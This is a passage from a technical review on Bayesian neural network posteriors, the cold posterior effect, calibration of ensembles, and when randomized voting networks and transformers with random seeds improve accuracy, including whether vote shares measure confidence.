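For a long time nobody could compare these methods with the posterior of a realistic network. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) made the first such comparison in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, by running HMC regardless of how much computation it took. They used a 20-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in 10 classes, and spread the computation over 512 specialized processors. Each sample took 70,248 steps. Three separate chains produced 720 usable samples, using as much computation as 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training.

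They then compared HMC with the methods that need less compute, using new photographs of the same kind. Agreement is the share of photographs for which a method has the same top class as HMC. Distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the method's class probabilities and HMC's, averaged over photographs. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two, which shows how much HMC's results vary between chains.

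| Method | Accuracy | Agreement | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| Best stochastic-gradient MCMC | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 |
| Simplest stochastic-gradient MCMC | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| Single network, SGD | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |

The ensemble's predictions were about as close to HMC's as those of the simplest form of stochastic-gradient MCMC, and closer than those of variational inference, even though the ensemble was the only one of the three not designed to approximate a posterior. Izmailov and colleagues take this as support for interpreting ensembles as Bayesian. It is good evidence for this network, but it concerns only predictions, and even the best approximation was further from HMC than the HMC chains were from each other.

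HMC is an imperfect reference. The three chains gave similar predictions for most photographs, but some individual weights differed so much between chains that each chain had clearly explored only part of the posterior. No test can rule out that all three missed an important region.

A close match to the posterior did not guarantee the best calibration. On CIFAR-10, the single network was strongly overconfident, while all other methods, including HMC, were somewhat underconfident. Deep ensembles and variational inference were the best calibrated, even though variational inference was the furthest from HMC among the methods that average several predictions. Exact Bayesian inference is calibrated only if the prior and the likelihood are correct, so HMC's underconfidence suggests that at least one of them was wrong.

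### Why do sharpened posteriors predict better?

A year earlier, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) had raised a more basic doubt in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* They raised the posterior to a power 1/T, where T is called the temperature:

p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/T)

A temperature T of 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and a lower temperature gives a "cold" posterior. A cold posterior concentrates on the most probable weights, as if the data set contained 1/T copies of every example. In the one-weight classifier, the weights −0.5, 1 and 2.5 had posterior probabilities of 0.19, 0.36 and 0.45. At T = 0.5 these become 0.09, 0.35 and 0.56, and at T = 0.1 the weight 2.5 has a probability of 0.91.

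Wenzel and colleagues sampled weights with stochastic-gradient MCMC and found that the ordinary posterior predicted worse than a single network trained by SGD. Sharpening the posterior with a temperature below 0.1 made it predict better than that network on CIFAR-10, and temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2 worked best for classifying film reviews. Sharpening also improved the calibration error and the Brier score on CIFAR-10. Many earlier papers had used sharpened posteriors too, some by accident.

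If the prior, the likelihood and the computation are all correct, no temperature other than T = 1 should do better on average, so Wenzel and colleagues looked for a fault in each. On small artificial problems where the prior was correct by design, their sampler agreed with HMC and worked best at T = 1. On real data, changing the batch size did not remove the effect. They mainly suspected the prior. Networks drawn from the usual Gaussian prior tended to assign nearly all photographs to the same few classes, which makes that prior very implausible, but changing its variance did not help.

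Later work offered several explanations:

- **Data augmentation.** Engineers often add shifted and mirrored copies of the training images, which the likelihood does not account for. Izmailov and colleagues reran Wenzel and colleagues' code without these copies, and the effect disappeared. With HMC on film reviews, T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log loss of all the temperatures they tried.
- **Curated labels.** Laurence Aitchison argued in 2021 that data sets mostly keep images on which several people agreed. If three people had to choose the same label, its likelihood should be p³ rather than p, which has the same effect on the likelihood as a temperature of 1/3.
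- **The prior.** Vincent Fortuin and colleagues found in 2022 that priors allowing more very large weights weakened the effect in some networks.
- **The approximation.** In Odgers and colleagues' analysis, mean-field inference is too uncertain on familiar inputs even if the prior and likelihood are correct. A lower temperature scales down its variance and brings the predictions closer to those of the exact posterior.

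The most recent comparison supports the last explanation. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) tested seven methods with four priors on three image data sets, without data augmentation, at temperatures from 1 down to one ten-millionth. Lowering the temperature strongly improved the results of Bayes by Backprop and IVON, had mixed effects on the Laplace approximation, and changed little for repulsive ensembles. The choice of prior made almost no difference.

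The mean-field approximation cannot be the only cause, because Wenzel and colleagues found the effect without using it. Augmentation does not fully explain the effect either. Cheng and colleagues found the effect without augmentation, and they cite a 2022 study in which it persisted even when the likelihood accounted for augmentation correctly. The effect probably has different causes in different networks.

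Cheng and colleagues advise users to choose the temperature by testing on held-out data. This is sensible, but the network's calibration then depends on comparing its predictions with known answers, and Bayes' theorem no longer guarantees it.

### Calibration on familiar data

Averaging over samples can greatly improve calibration, even if the approximation is crude. Shen and colleagues trained an 18-layer classifier on CIFAR-100 with SGD and with IVON. They evaluated IVON once with only the mean weights and once with 64 samples.

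| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error (ECE) | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 74.5% | 0.113 | 1.08 |
| IVON, mean weights | 74.5% | 0.152 | 1.28 |
| IVON, 64 samples | 75.1% | 0.021 | 0.91 |

The two IVON rows come from the same training run. Averaging the predictions reduced the calibration error from 0.152 to 0.021, while accuracy barely changed. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the error fell less, from 0.035 to 0.022, compared with 0.038 for SGD.

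In tests by Cheng and colleagues, the variational methods Bayes by Backprop and IVON had the weakest overall results, even at their best temperatures. The Laplace approximation did well on log loss but poorly on calibration error. Repulsive ensembles did well throughout, often matching or beating SGD. Tuning may partly explain why these results differ from those of Shen and colleagues. Cheng and colleagues had a limited tuning budget and chose the settings with the highest accuracy, which may not give the best calibration.

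Ensembles have a calibration problem of their own, which is that averaging well-calibrated networks can produce an underconfident result. The confidence of the average can never exceed the average confidence of the members, because members that prefer different classes partly cancel out. The ensemble is nevertheless usually right more often than its members. If the members have an accuracy and an average confidence of 80%, and the ensemble is right 84% of the time, its average confidence is still at most 80%. Fredsgaard and Schmidt therefore recommend calibrating the ensemble as a whole. A common way is to divide all class scores by a constant before the softmax, chosen to minimize the log loss on held-out data. (This constant is also called a temperature, but it acts on the scores rather than on the posterior.)

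Ensembles also did best in a recent test on tabular data. A prior-data fitted network learns Bayesian prediction from many artificial data sets. It then takes an entire new data set as input and outputs a predictive distribution in a single run. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) tested how good that distribution is in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* They generated artificial labels with a small Bayesian network so that they could compute a reference by MCMC, with 24 chains per data set. The prior-data fitted network came very close to the reference, but MCMC remained slightly better.

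The weights of such a network are uncertain too, since separate training runs give different predictions on some inputs. Hülskamp and colleagues therefore averaged over weights in three ways and tested the results on 30 real data sets. The measure was the log predictive density, which is the log loss with its sign reversed. With 1,000 rows of data, which is within the range of sizes used in training, the gains across four sizes of network were:

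| Method | Compared with | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble, 4 or 8 members | Its average member | 1.7% to 3.1% |
| IVON, 64 samples | Its own mean weights | 0.2% to 2.5% |
| Stochastic-gradient MCMC | The ensemble it started from | 0.1% to 0.4% |

The baselines differ, so the MCMC row shows only that exploring around each member adds little to an ensemble. IVON improved the smallest network most and the other three by at most 0.7%. Both results suggest that most of the useful variation lies between separate training runs rather than around a single solution. In a larger test with full-size networks, an ensemble of eight beat its average member on all 51 data sets.

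Such comparisons are less reliable when results vary more between training runs. Zhan and colleagues trained each method 50 times on six regression data sets, using between 10 and 2,000 training examples and drawing a new random training set for each repetition. They measured how much the test score, which rates the whole predictive distribution, varied between repetitions.

For Monte Carlo dropout and Bayes by Backprop, this variation mostly shrank steadily as the training set grew. For single networks and ensembles of five that also predicted the noise level of each outcome, it sometimes rose sharply at intermediate training set sizes. In the worst case, on bicycle rentals in Seoul, a single network's score had a 5.9% chance of being within 10% of the average over all 50 repetitions. Using a different training loss for the noise level greatly reduced the problem.

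The steady results for dropout concern how much a test score varies between training runs. Osband's objection is about the spread of one trained network's predictions, so these results do not answer it. They do show that a single run on a small data set can rank methods wrongly. This error is less likely in the image comparisons, because they used much larger training sets and repeated each experiment three times. In Izmailov and colleagues' study, the accuracy of every method that averages predictions varied by less than half a percentage point between runs, while ensembles and variational inference differed by about two points.

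## How does a voting network turn random numbers into a better answer?

Averaging over sampled weights can make a network more accurate as well as better calibrated. The gain in accuracy is a by-product for a Bayesian network but the sole purpose of a voting network.

### Amplification

Suppose there are two classes, and each sample has a 2/3 probability of being right on a certain input, independently of the others. A majority vote of three samples is right if at least two of them are, which has a probability of (2/3)³ + 3 × (2/3)² × (1/3) ≈ 0.74.

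The general rule follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages. If we average n independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the average falls short of its expected value by t or more with a probability of at most e^(−2nt²). To apply this to a vote, we give each sample a 1 if it is right and a 0 if it is wrong. If each sample is right with a probability of 1/2 + ε, the expected average is also 1/2 + ε. The vote can fail only if the average is 1/2 or less, which means that it falls short by at least ε. Therefore

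P(vote is right) ≥ 1 − e^(−2ε²n)

Sieradzki and colleagues base their networks on this bound. With ε = 1/6, as in the example, it compares with the exact probabilities as follows:

| Samples | Vote is right | Hoeffding's lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.054 |
| 3 | 0.741 | 0.154 |
| 11 | 0.878 | 0.457 |
| 101 | 0.9997 | 0.996 |

For a few samples, the bound is far above the true chance of error, but it shows that this chance shrinks exponentially as the number of samples grows. Taking ln(1/β) / (2ε²) samples is enough to push it below β. For a 1% chance of error, that is 83 samples if ε is 1/6 and about 23,000 if ε is 0.01.

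With more than two classes, the right answer can win with far less than half of the votes. A bound for this case comes from von Oswald, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers*. Let Δ be the lead of the right answer, which is its probability minus that of the most common wrong answer. By Hoeffding's inequality, any given wrong answer gets at least as many votes as the right one with a probability of at most e^(−nΔ²/2). If there are W possible wrong answers, the vote fails with a probability of at most W times that, so (2/Δ²) × ln(W/β) samples are enough. (The paper's appendix prints the fraction W/β upside down.)

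Suppose there are 100 classes, the right one has a probability of 5%, and the others share the rest equally. A single sample is wrong 95% of the time, but the bound guarantees that a vote of about 11,300 samples is right 99% of the time. The bound is this high because it also has to cover less favourable distributions, and a few hundred samples would be enough here. Sieradzki and colleagues expect voting to help more when there are many classes, since each sample then has more room for error.

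### Inputs on which the vote does harm

Voting makes the network less accurate if there are two classes and each sample is right with a probability of only 0.4. A vote of 101 samples is then right in about 2% of cases. With very many samples, the vote always gives the network's most likely answer for an input, whether that answer is right or wrong. Whether voting helps on a whole test set therefore depends on how the mistakes are spread over the inputs. In each row of this table, a single sample is wrong about 10% of the time.

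| Which samples are wrong | Error of the vote |
|---|---|
| 10% of the samples on every input | 0% |
| All samples on a tenth of the inputs | 10% |
| Just over half of the samples on a fifth of the inputs | 20% |

The last row shows the worst case for voting. Whenever the vote is wrong on an input, at least half of the samples are wrong on it too. So if the vote is wrong on a fraction V of the inputs, single samples are wrong at least V/2 of the time, and the vote can err at most twice as often as a single sample.

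*How many classifiers do we need?* (2024) notes that this factor-two bound cannot be improved without further information but has little practical use. According to *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026), one reason is that the bound does not account for whether voters make different mistakes. *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015) describes the opposite extreme to the last row. If the samples are right slightly more than half of the time on every input, a single sample is almost useless and the vote is perfect, yet the bound still allows the vote an error of nearly 100%.

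Voting does not reduce accuracy if a condition called competence holds, which requires narrow wins to be at least as common as narrow losses. Formally, for any t between 0 and 1/2, the fraction of samples that are wrong must fall between t and 1/2 on at least as many inputs as it falls between 1/2 and 1 − t. The last row of the table violates this condition because it contains narrow losses and no narrow wins. Checking for competence requires labelled data, since a narrow win and a narrow loss look the same from the votes alone.

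### Coin-flipping networks

Sieradzki and colleagues measure a coin-flipping network by its random accuracy, the fraction of inputs on which its most probable output is right. This equals the accuracy of a vote over infinitely many samples, and in experiments they estimate it from a finite number.

Random accuracy ignores the size of the lead. With two classes, a network whose right answer leads by one in a million on every input has a random accuracy of 100%, but Hoeffding's bound guarantees that the vote is 99% reliable only with about nine trillion samples. The theoretical results below show that the right answer leads, so we also have to check how many samples the vote needs to pick it reliably.

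### Recognizing a ball with two neurons

In the main example, the network must decide whether a point x in d dimensions lies inside or outside a ball of radius R around the origin. A single linear classifier cannot do this because it divides the space along a flat boundary, but a vote of random linear classifiers can.

We start with a random direction u, a list of d numbers that each come from the standard normal distribution. The classifier answers "outside" if u·x = u₁x₁ + … + u_d x_d is greater than a fixed threshold b. For a given point, u·x follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of ‖x‖, the distance of the point from the centre. If Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is below z, then

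P(u·x > b) = 1 − Φ(b/‖x‖)

If b is positive, this probability rises with the distance, as it should, but it stays below 1/2, so the vote would always be "inside". If b is negative, the probability is above 1/2 everywhere, so the vote would always be "outside".

A biased coin solves the problem. With a probability of α, which we choose between 1/2 and 1, the network uses the test above. Otherwise it answers "outside" without looking at the point. The probability of "outside" becomes

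(1 − α) + α(1 − Φ(b/‖x‖)) = 1 − αΦ(b/‖x‖)

Now we choose b so that this is exactly 1/2 on the surface of the ball, where ‖x‖ = R. This requires Φ(b/R) = 1/(2α), which gives

b = R × Φ⁻¹(1/(2α))

The probability of "outside" rises steadily with the distance and is 1/2 on the surface of the ball, so it is below 1/2 everywhere inside and above 1/2 everywhere outside. The random accuracy is therefore 100%, except on the surface, where the vote is a tie.

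Two neurons are enough to compute this. The first calculates o = u·x − b − 1. The second outputs the sign of t × o + 1, where t is 1 with probability α and 0 otherwise. If t is 1, the output is the sign of u·x − b, and if t is 0, the output is always positive, which means "outside".

For a ball of radius 1 and α = 2/3, the threshold b is 0.674. The last column of the table gives the number of samples that Hoeffding's bound requires for a vote that is right 99% of the time.

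| Distance from the centre | Probability of "outside" | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 83 |
| 0.5 | 0.392 | about 200 |
| 0.9 | 0.485 | about 9,600 |
| 1.1 | 0.513 | about 13,100 |
| 2 | 0.579 | about 370 |

Even at the centre of the ball, a third of the votes are wrong. Points near the surface need the most samples, and in high dimensions most of the ball's volume is near the surface. In 100 dimensions, half of the volume lies within 0.7% of the radius from the surface. For a point at that depth, the bound requires about 2.3 million samples, each with 100 new random weights.

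For such points, the number still grows only moderately with the dimension d, roughly as d². Sieradzki and colleagues prove that the total computation is polynomial in d, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of d, unless too many inputs lie extremely close to the surface.

### How much does randomness save?

They compare this with a result about deterministic two-layer networks from *Depth-Width Tradeoffs in Approximating Natural Functions with Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2016). For some input distributions, the mean squared error of such a network on the ball stays above c/d⁴, where c is a constant, unless its width is exponential in d. A network with two neurons would be far smaller.

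However, Safran and Shamir's two-layer networks output a plain weighted sum, while the coin-flipping network ends in a threshold and the vote adds another. Safran and Shamir also show that a deterministic network with three layers needs only polynomial width. It approximates the square of each coordinate, adds the squares to get the squared distance from the centre, and compares the sum with R².

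We can also make the coin-flipping network deterministic by drawing n pairs of u and t once and keeping them fixed. Sieradzki and colleagues show that a single neuron can implement each pair, so the resulting network has n fixed hidden neurons and an output that takes the majority. The best choice of n pairs is at least as accurate as the average choice, so some such network is at least as accurate as the random vote. Its size is polynomial in d. The random network therefore needs only two neurons instead of polynomially many, because it runs the same two many times. Randomness gives no exponential advantage over a deterministic network with a threshold at the end.

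The ball is an unusually convenient problem because the right distribution of weights is easy to sample. Sieradzki and colleagues also prove a much more general theorem about hypernetworks, whose weights come from a generator. It covers any division of the number line into two classes that don't alternate too quickly. For each such division, some generator produces weights that make a plain linear classifier right with probability above 1/2 at every point except the boundaries between classes. For inputs with d numbers, the theorem uses a two-layer network with about 2d neurons instead of the linear classifier.

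The theorem moves the difficulty of a problem into the generator, which has to encode the solution. Sieradzki and colleagues acknowledge that this generator is as complex as a deterministic network for the same problem. In 2020, Dwaracherla and colleagues had proved a complementary result, that a very simple generator is enough if the other network is complex. Sieradzki and colleagues conjecture that the smallest network for any classification problem is a coin-flipping one between these extremes. Their evidence is the ball comparison, so its weakness also applies to the conjecture.

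### A gain that did not come from voting

The test on photographs used a hypernetwork in which only the last layer is random. An ordinary network turns each photograph into 256 numbers, which a linear layer classifies. The generator picks a class at random, produces a typical list of 256 numbers for it, and turns that list into weights for the linear layer. Counting votes gives no useful gradient for training, so the training loss averages the class probabilities over 125 samples for CIFAR-100 and 25 for CIFAR-10.

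The deterministic network used for comparison had the same design but an ordinary last layer. Two further checks modified the trained hypernetwork. One replaced the random weights of the last layer with their average, which made the network deterministic. The other kept the part that produces the 256 numbers and trained an ordinary last layer on top. The table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-100 in percent. Depth is the number of blocks in the part that produces the 256 numbers.

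| Depth | Deterministic | Vote | Average weights | New last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 44.23 | 45.29 | 44.82 | 43.09 |
| 10 | 58.09 | 61.24 | 61.25 | 59.10 |
| 14 | 65.16 | 66.48 | 66.38 | 65.94 |
| 20 | 67.68 | 69.26 | 69.29 | 69.02 |
| 56 | 72.23 | 72.00 | 72.01 | 71.65 |

The voting network beat the deterministic one by 3.15 percentage points at depth 10, but the gain was gone at depth 56. On CIFAR-10 it was gone by depth 20, where the deterministic network scored 92.89% and the voting network 92.37%. Sieradzki and colleagues had expected this, because a deep network can separate the classes so well that one fixed linear layer is enough.

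At depth 10, the average weights scored 61.25% without any sampling or voting, so the vote cannot have caused the gain. Sieradzki and colleagues conclude that the generator had learned a "highly concentrated" distribution, meaning that it produced nearly the same weights for every seed. With a new last layer, accuracy was one point above the deterministic network, which suggests that training with a random last layer had made the 256 numbers more useful. The other two points of the gain depended on last-layer weights that ordinary training did not find.

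Accuracy on CIFAR-100 also rose when the hypernetwork used more samples than in training. The extra samples probably only cancelled out noise that the generator had added, rather than amplifying accuracy, since the average weights did just as well. At depth 6, the vote was half a point better than the average weights. This is the only result where sampling may have helped noticeably, and the paper gives no standard deviation for it. The paper's dropout network, by contrast, did depend on its samples.

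### When is a seed worth using?

The hypernetwork could have made its output depend on the seed, but training mostly removed that dependence. Von Oswald and colleagues examine when training favors keeping it. They use transformers, the design behind most language models, and supply the seed as extra numbers in the input. Training can make a transformer ignore these numbers by setting their weights to zero.

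If a network can fit the data perfectly without random numbers, it has nothing to gain from them. This agrees with the results for the deepest hypernetworks. But even a network that is too small for its task may have no use for a seed, depending on the loss. Consider a network that can handle only one of two inputs at a time, and whose seed determines which one:

| Seed | Loss on input A | Loss on input B | Average loss | Worst loss |
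|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Always 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 or 2 at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Drawing the seed at random does not improve the average loss. This is one half of Yao's minimax principle, which the computer scientist Andrew Yao published in 1977. For any distribution of inputs x and seeds r,

lowest over r of [average over x of the loss] ≤ average over x and r of the loss ≤ highest over x of [average over r of the loss]

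The inequality on the left holds because the lowest of several numbers cannot be higher than their average. Averaged over the inputs, some fixed seed is therefore at least as good as a random one. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over the training examples, so it does not favor networks that use their seed.

A random seed does help if the goal is to minimize the worst-case loss, which falls from 1 to 0.5 in the table. Von Oswald and colleagues explain this by imagining an opponent who knows the network and chooses its input but cannot predict the seed. Such an opponent always beats a rock-paper-scissors player who always chooses rock, but has no advantage over one who chooses at random. They prove that a random seed strictly lowers the worst-case loss whenever several fixed seeds tie for the lowest worst-case loss and no single input is the worst for all of them.

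The worst input is usually hard to find during training, so they approximate the worst-case loss. For n training inputs and m seeds, they minimize

[ (1/n) × sum over inputs of (average loss over the m seeds)^q ]^(1/q)

This is called a q-norm. With q = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as q grows it approaches the loss on the worst input. If nine inputs have a loss of 0.1 and a tenth has a loss of 1, the q-norm is 0.19 for q = 1, 0.79 for q = 10 and 0.98 for q = 100. The formula averages the loss over the seeds before raising it to the power q, so a network can make up for failing on an input with one seed by succeeding on it with another. In the two-input example, a random seed gives a lower loss than a fixed one for any q above 1. With q = 2, the loss is 0.5 for a random seed and 0.71 for a fixed one.

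Yao's principle, as used here, compares single samples, but Sieradzki and colleagues score the combined result of many samples, which can be better on average than any single one. The same reasoning applies to lists of seeds, so some fixed list of n seeds is at least as good, on average over the inputs, as n random ones. We used this argument to make the ball classifier deterministic.

If the number of possible inputs is finite, a fixed list of seeds can even match a random vote on every input. Suppose the input has B bits and each sample is right with probability 2/3 on every input. A vote of n samples then fails on any given input with probability at most e^(−n/18). There are 2^B inputs, so a random list of n seeds fails on at most 2^B × e^(−n/18) of them on average. If this average is below 1, at least one list fails on no input. For 100 bits, 1,248 seeds are enough.

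This argument goes back to Leonard Adleman. Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart (2025) apply it to neural networks in *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning*. They prove that if a randomized circuit is right more than half of the time on every input, a deterministic network that takes the majority over fixed seeds can replace it. In the worst case, a random seed therefore gives a network an advantage over deterministic networks of the same size, but a larger deterministic network can match it. The proof does not identify the fixed seeds, and von Oswald and colleagues note that no general efficient method for finding a good seed is known.

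### Three tests with transformers

Von Oswald and colleagues first tested memory. A small transformer reads up to 20 items, each with a key and a value of five bits, and must then return the value for one of the keys. Its memory is too small to hold all 20. If it always stores the same items, it fails whenever someone asks for another. If it instead stores M of N items at random, the requested item is missing with a probability of only 1 − M/N.

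Voting can then recover every item, as long as the wrong guesses don't agree with each other. Suppose the memory holds 5 of 20 items and the network guesses the bits of the others at random. Each bit is right in 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5% of samples, so a majority vote over many samples is almost always right. If the network instead output 0 for every missing bit, a bit whose true value is 1 would be right in only 25% of samples, and the vote would fail.

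They trained versions with a fixed seed and with fresh seeds, each on the average loss and on the q-norm. As Yao's principle suggests, fresh seeds made no difference with the average loss. On each input, the network was either right for practically all seeds or wrong for practically all of them. As they increased q, the predictions began to vary with the seed at around q = 16, and at q = 32 the network had some chance of success on every input. With q = 100 and 30 seeds per input in training, the vote was almost always right, even on difficult inputs. (They measure performance on difficult inputs by the 95th percentile of the loss, so a few inputs may be worse.)

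The next test was graph colouring, in which the network must give each of ten points in a ring one of three colours so that neighbours differ. Each point can exchange information only with its neighbours, and the transformer has too few layers for all the points to coordinate. A deterministic network can succeed on many arrangements of the points but fails on the rest. With q above 3, networks with fresh seeds had a clear advantage, and voting brought their success rate close to 100%.

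A ring of ten has 1,026 valid colourings, and it is easy to check whether a colouring is valid, so instead of taking a vote, one could run the network repeatedly until it produces a valid one. Von Oswald and colleagues mention this alternative for problems whose answers are easy to check. Voting is more useful for problems whose answers are difficult to check.

In this test, random inputs also worked better than drawing the colours at random from the probabilities given by a network with a fixed seed. A likely reason is that those draws pick each point's colour separately, so neighbours can clash, whereas a shared random seed can coordinate their colours.

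Later work on language models suggests a similar explanation. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) tested models that receive a random prefix before the task. The prefix produced varied and original answers even when the model always chose the most probable next piece of text, and in some settings it worked better than choosing the pieces at random. The prefix may help a model coordinate several connected choices in advance, but the paper leaves open why the method works and whether it helps beyond simple artificial tasks. The method is also meant to produce variety rather than a majority for one right answer.

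In the last test, which involved no vote, a transformer moves through a five-by-five grid in search of a treasure. It has 25 steps to explore, then returns to the start and has another 25 to use what it has learned. In training, von Oswald and colleagues tried every treasure position and trained on the one with the worst average result over 10 seeds. The trained network explored along different paths for different seeds. It did far better on the worst position than a network trained on the average loss, and almost as well on average. That network also received a random seed but took the same path every time. A version with a fixed seed and the worst-case loss did not train properly, so the test cannot show how much of the improvement came from the randomness and how much from the loss.

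All three tasks are small and artificial. Von Oswald and colleagues describe their evidence as a first conceptual step and leave larger networks to future work. Using m seeds multiplies the memory and the time for training and prediction by about m. Trying every possible worst case is feasible in a grid of 25 squares but not in most real environments.

### Imposed and learned randomness

Von Oswald and colleagues write that Bayesian methods, dropout and ensembles make a network random by design, while in their method the network learns whether to use randomness. They suggest that a network could also learn a distribution over its weights this way, without a prior or Bayes' theorem.

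Such a distribution would mean something different from a posterior. The memory network's samples disagree because it cannot store all the items and the training loss rewards it for storing different ones each time. A larger memory could make the samples agree, but more training data would not, because the data came from a random generator that could already supply as many examples as needed.

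## Is the share of votes a measure of confidence?

If 60 of 100 samples answer "cat", the vote share of 60% estimates only how often this network answers "cat" on this photograph. The share need not equal the probability that the photograph shows a cat, because counting votes doesn't involve comparing the answers with the truth.

It is easy to confuse the vote share, the chance that more votes would change the winner, and the chance that the winner is right. Suppose the only possible answers are "cat" and "dog", and "cat" gets 60% in votes of different sizes. If we treat every split as equally likely before voting, we can calculate for each size the chance that "dog" would win in the long run.

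| Votes for "cat" | Vote share | Chance that "dog" would win in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 27% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 2% |
| 600 of 1,000 | 60% | Less than one in a billion |

More votes make us more certain of the winner, but the vote share stays at 60%. The table omits the chance that the photograph shows a cat because no number of votes can determine it.

In the previous section's bounds, the number of votes needed grows as 1/Δ², where Δ is the winner's lead, so halving the lead quadruples the number of votes. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* that far fewer votes are not enough in general. They also show that about 1/Δ runs are enough if a separate scoring method can recognize the right answer, because that answer then has to appear only once.

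### Voting amplifies the leading answer

We have already seen that voting amplifies the leading answer even if it is wrong. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, give a bound on how fast this happens. If the leading answer has probability p and a rival has probability q, then

P(the rival gets at least as many of n votes) ≤ (1 − (√p − √q)²)ⁿ

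If the right answer has a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.4, the chance that 500 votes fail to pick the right answer is at most one in 27,000. If the probabilities are swapped, the right answer has at most that chance of winning. In practice, Li and Long found that a wrong answer outvoted the right one on more than a quarter of the problems in a mathematics test for language models.

### Narrow wins that are always right

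The ball classifier from the previous section takes a majority vote on whether a point lies outside a ball of radius R, and the margin is often narrow. If we set its biased coin to α = 0.75, the threshold b is 0.43R. At twice the radius, 56% of the votes are "outside". The share rises with the distance but never reaches 62.5%. The full vote is always right, even though reading 56% as a probability would imply a 44% chance of error. By Hoeffding's bound, about 620 votes bring the chance of error at twice the radius below 1%, and a direct calculation shows that about 360 are enough.

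The share also depends on α, although α has no effect on the winner:

| α | "Inside" at the centre | "Outside" at twice the radius | "Outside" very far away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 55% | 59% | 72.5% |
| 0.75 | 75% | 56% | 62.5% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 51% | 52.5% |

All three versions give the same final answer at every point off the surface. But the vote is closer at the centre than far away when α = 0.55, and closer far away when α = 0.95. We therefore cannot even use the shares to tell which of the two points is harder, because the ranking depends on the engineer's arbitrary choice of α.

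With many classes, the winning share can be tiny. Sieradzki and colleagues describe a network that gives all classes almost the same probability, with a small advantage for the right one. Suppose that out of 100 classes, the right one gets 1.99% of the votes and each of the others gets 0.99%. A single sample is wrong 98% of the time, but the full vote is always right, with a winning share of 2%.

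The bound for many classes from the previous section requires about 184,000 votes to find the winner in this case with a 1% chance of error. Li and Long's bound requires only about 5,300 because it takes into account that any two classes together receive less than 3% of the votes, so the difference between their counts varies little.

### Unanimous votes that are wrong

A network can have a high vote share and still be wrong. The simplest example is a deterministic network, which gives the same answer every time it runs on the same input, so its vote share is 100% on every input, including those it gets wrong.

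Even a network that receives random numbers can vote almost unanimously. Sieradzki and colleagues plotted the lead of the right answer on each test photograph, with a negative lead where a wrong answer wins. For their hypernetwork, which generates the weights of its last layer from a seed, the lead on CIFAR-10 was close to either +1 or −1 on nearly all photographs. The plotted version was 81% accurate, so it was almost unanimously wrong on most of the remaining 19%. If it were unanimous on every photograph, with the same accuracy, its calibration error would be 0.19.

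Their dropout network on CIFAR-100, by contrast, was right on about 60% of the photographs, and its votes were often far from unanimous. Both networks were trained for voting and still behaved very differently, so we can't interpret a vote share without knowing how the particular network behaves.

### When are vote shares calibrated?

Vote shares are calibrated if a class that gets a share q of the votes is correct in a fraction q of such cases. This requires that, among inputs with the same vote shares, the true labels occur in the same proportions as the network's votes.

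Over many runs, the vote shares approach the predictive distribution if each run draws its weights from the exact posterior and then draws its answer at random from the resulting class probabilities. The shares are then calibrated under the same strong assumptions about the prior and the likelihood as any exact Bayesian prediction.

A voting network has no such guarantee. Random accuracy does not depend on the size of the lead, but the training loss does. It is the log loss of the averaged class probabilities, so a right answer with a probability of 2% has a loss of 3.9, while one with a probability of 100% has a loss of zero. Training therefore pushes the samples towards unanimity on every training example that the network can learn. Guo and colleagues attributed overconfidence in deterministic networks to the same pressure, so near-unanimous mistakes like the hypernetwork's are not surprising.

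Vote shares can also come from separately trained networks, with one vote per network. There is evidence that these shares are often nearly calibrated.

### Estimating the error from disagreement

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of networks with the same design and compared their answers on new photographs. The fraction of photographs on which two networks disagreed was close to the fraction that a single network got wrong. Measuring disagreement doesn't require labels, so this suggests a way to estimate the error without them.

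The table gives their averages for an 18-layer network trained on 10,000 photographs from CIFAR-10.

| Difference between the two networks | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training examples | 33.5% | 30.2% |
| Training examples | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights and training examples | 33.6% | 34.8% |

Two networks that are each wrong on 34% of the photographs could disagree on as few as 0%, if they made identical mistakes, or as many as 68%, if they were never wrong on the same photograph. Even networks trained on the same examples disagreed almost as often as they were wrong, although one would expect them to make mostly the same mistakes.

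Jiang and colleagues prove that the two rates are equal on average if the vote shares are calibrated. With two classes, the proof takes only a few lines. Consider all the inputs on which a fraction q of the networks votes for class 0. Two networks picked at random disagree if one votes for class 0 and the other for class 1, which has a probability of

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

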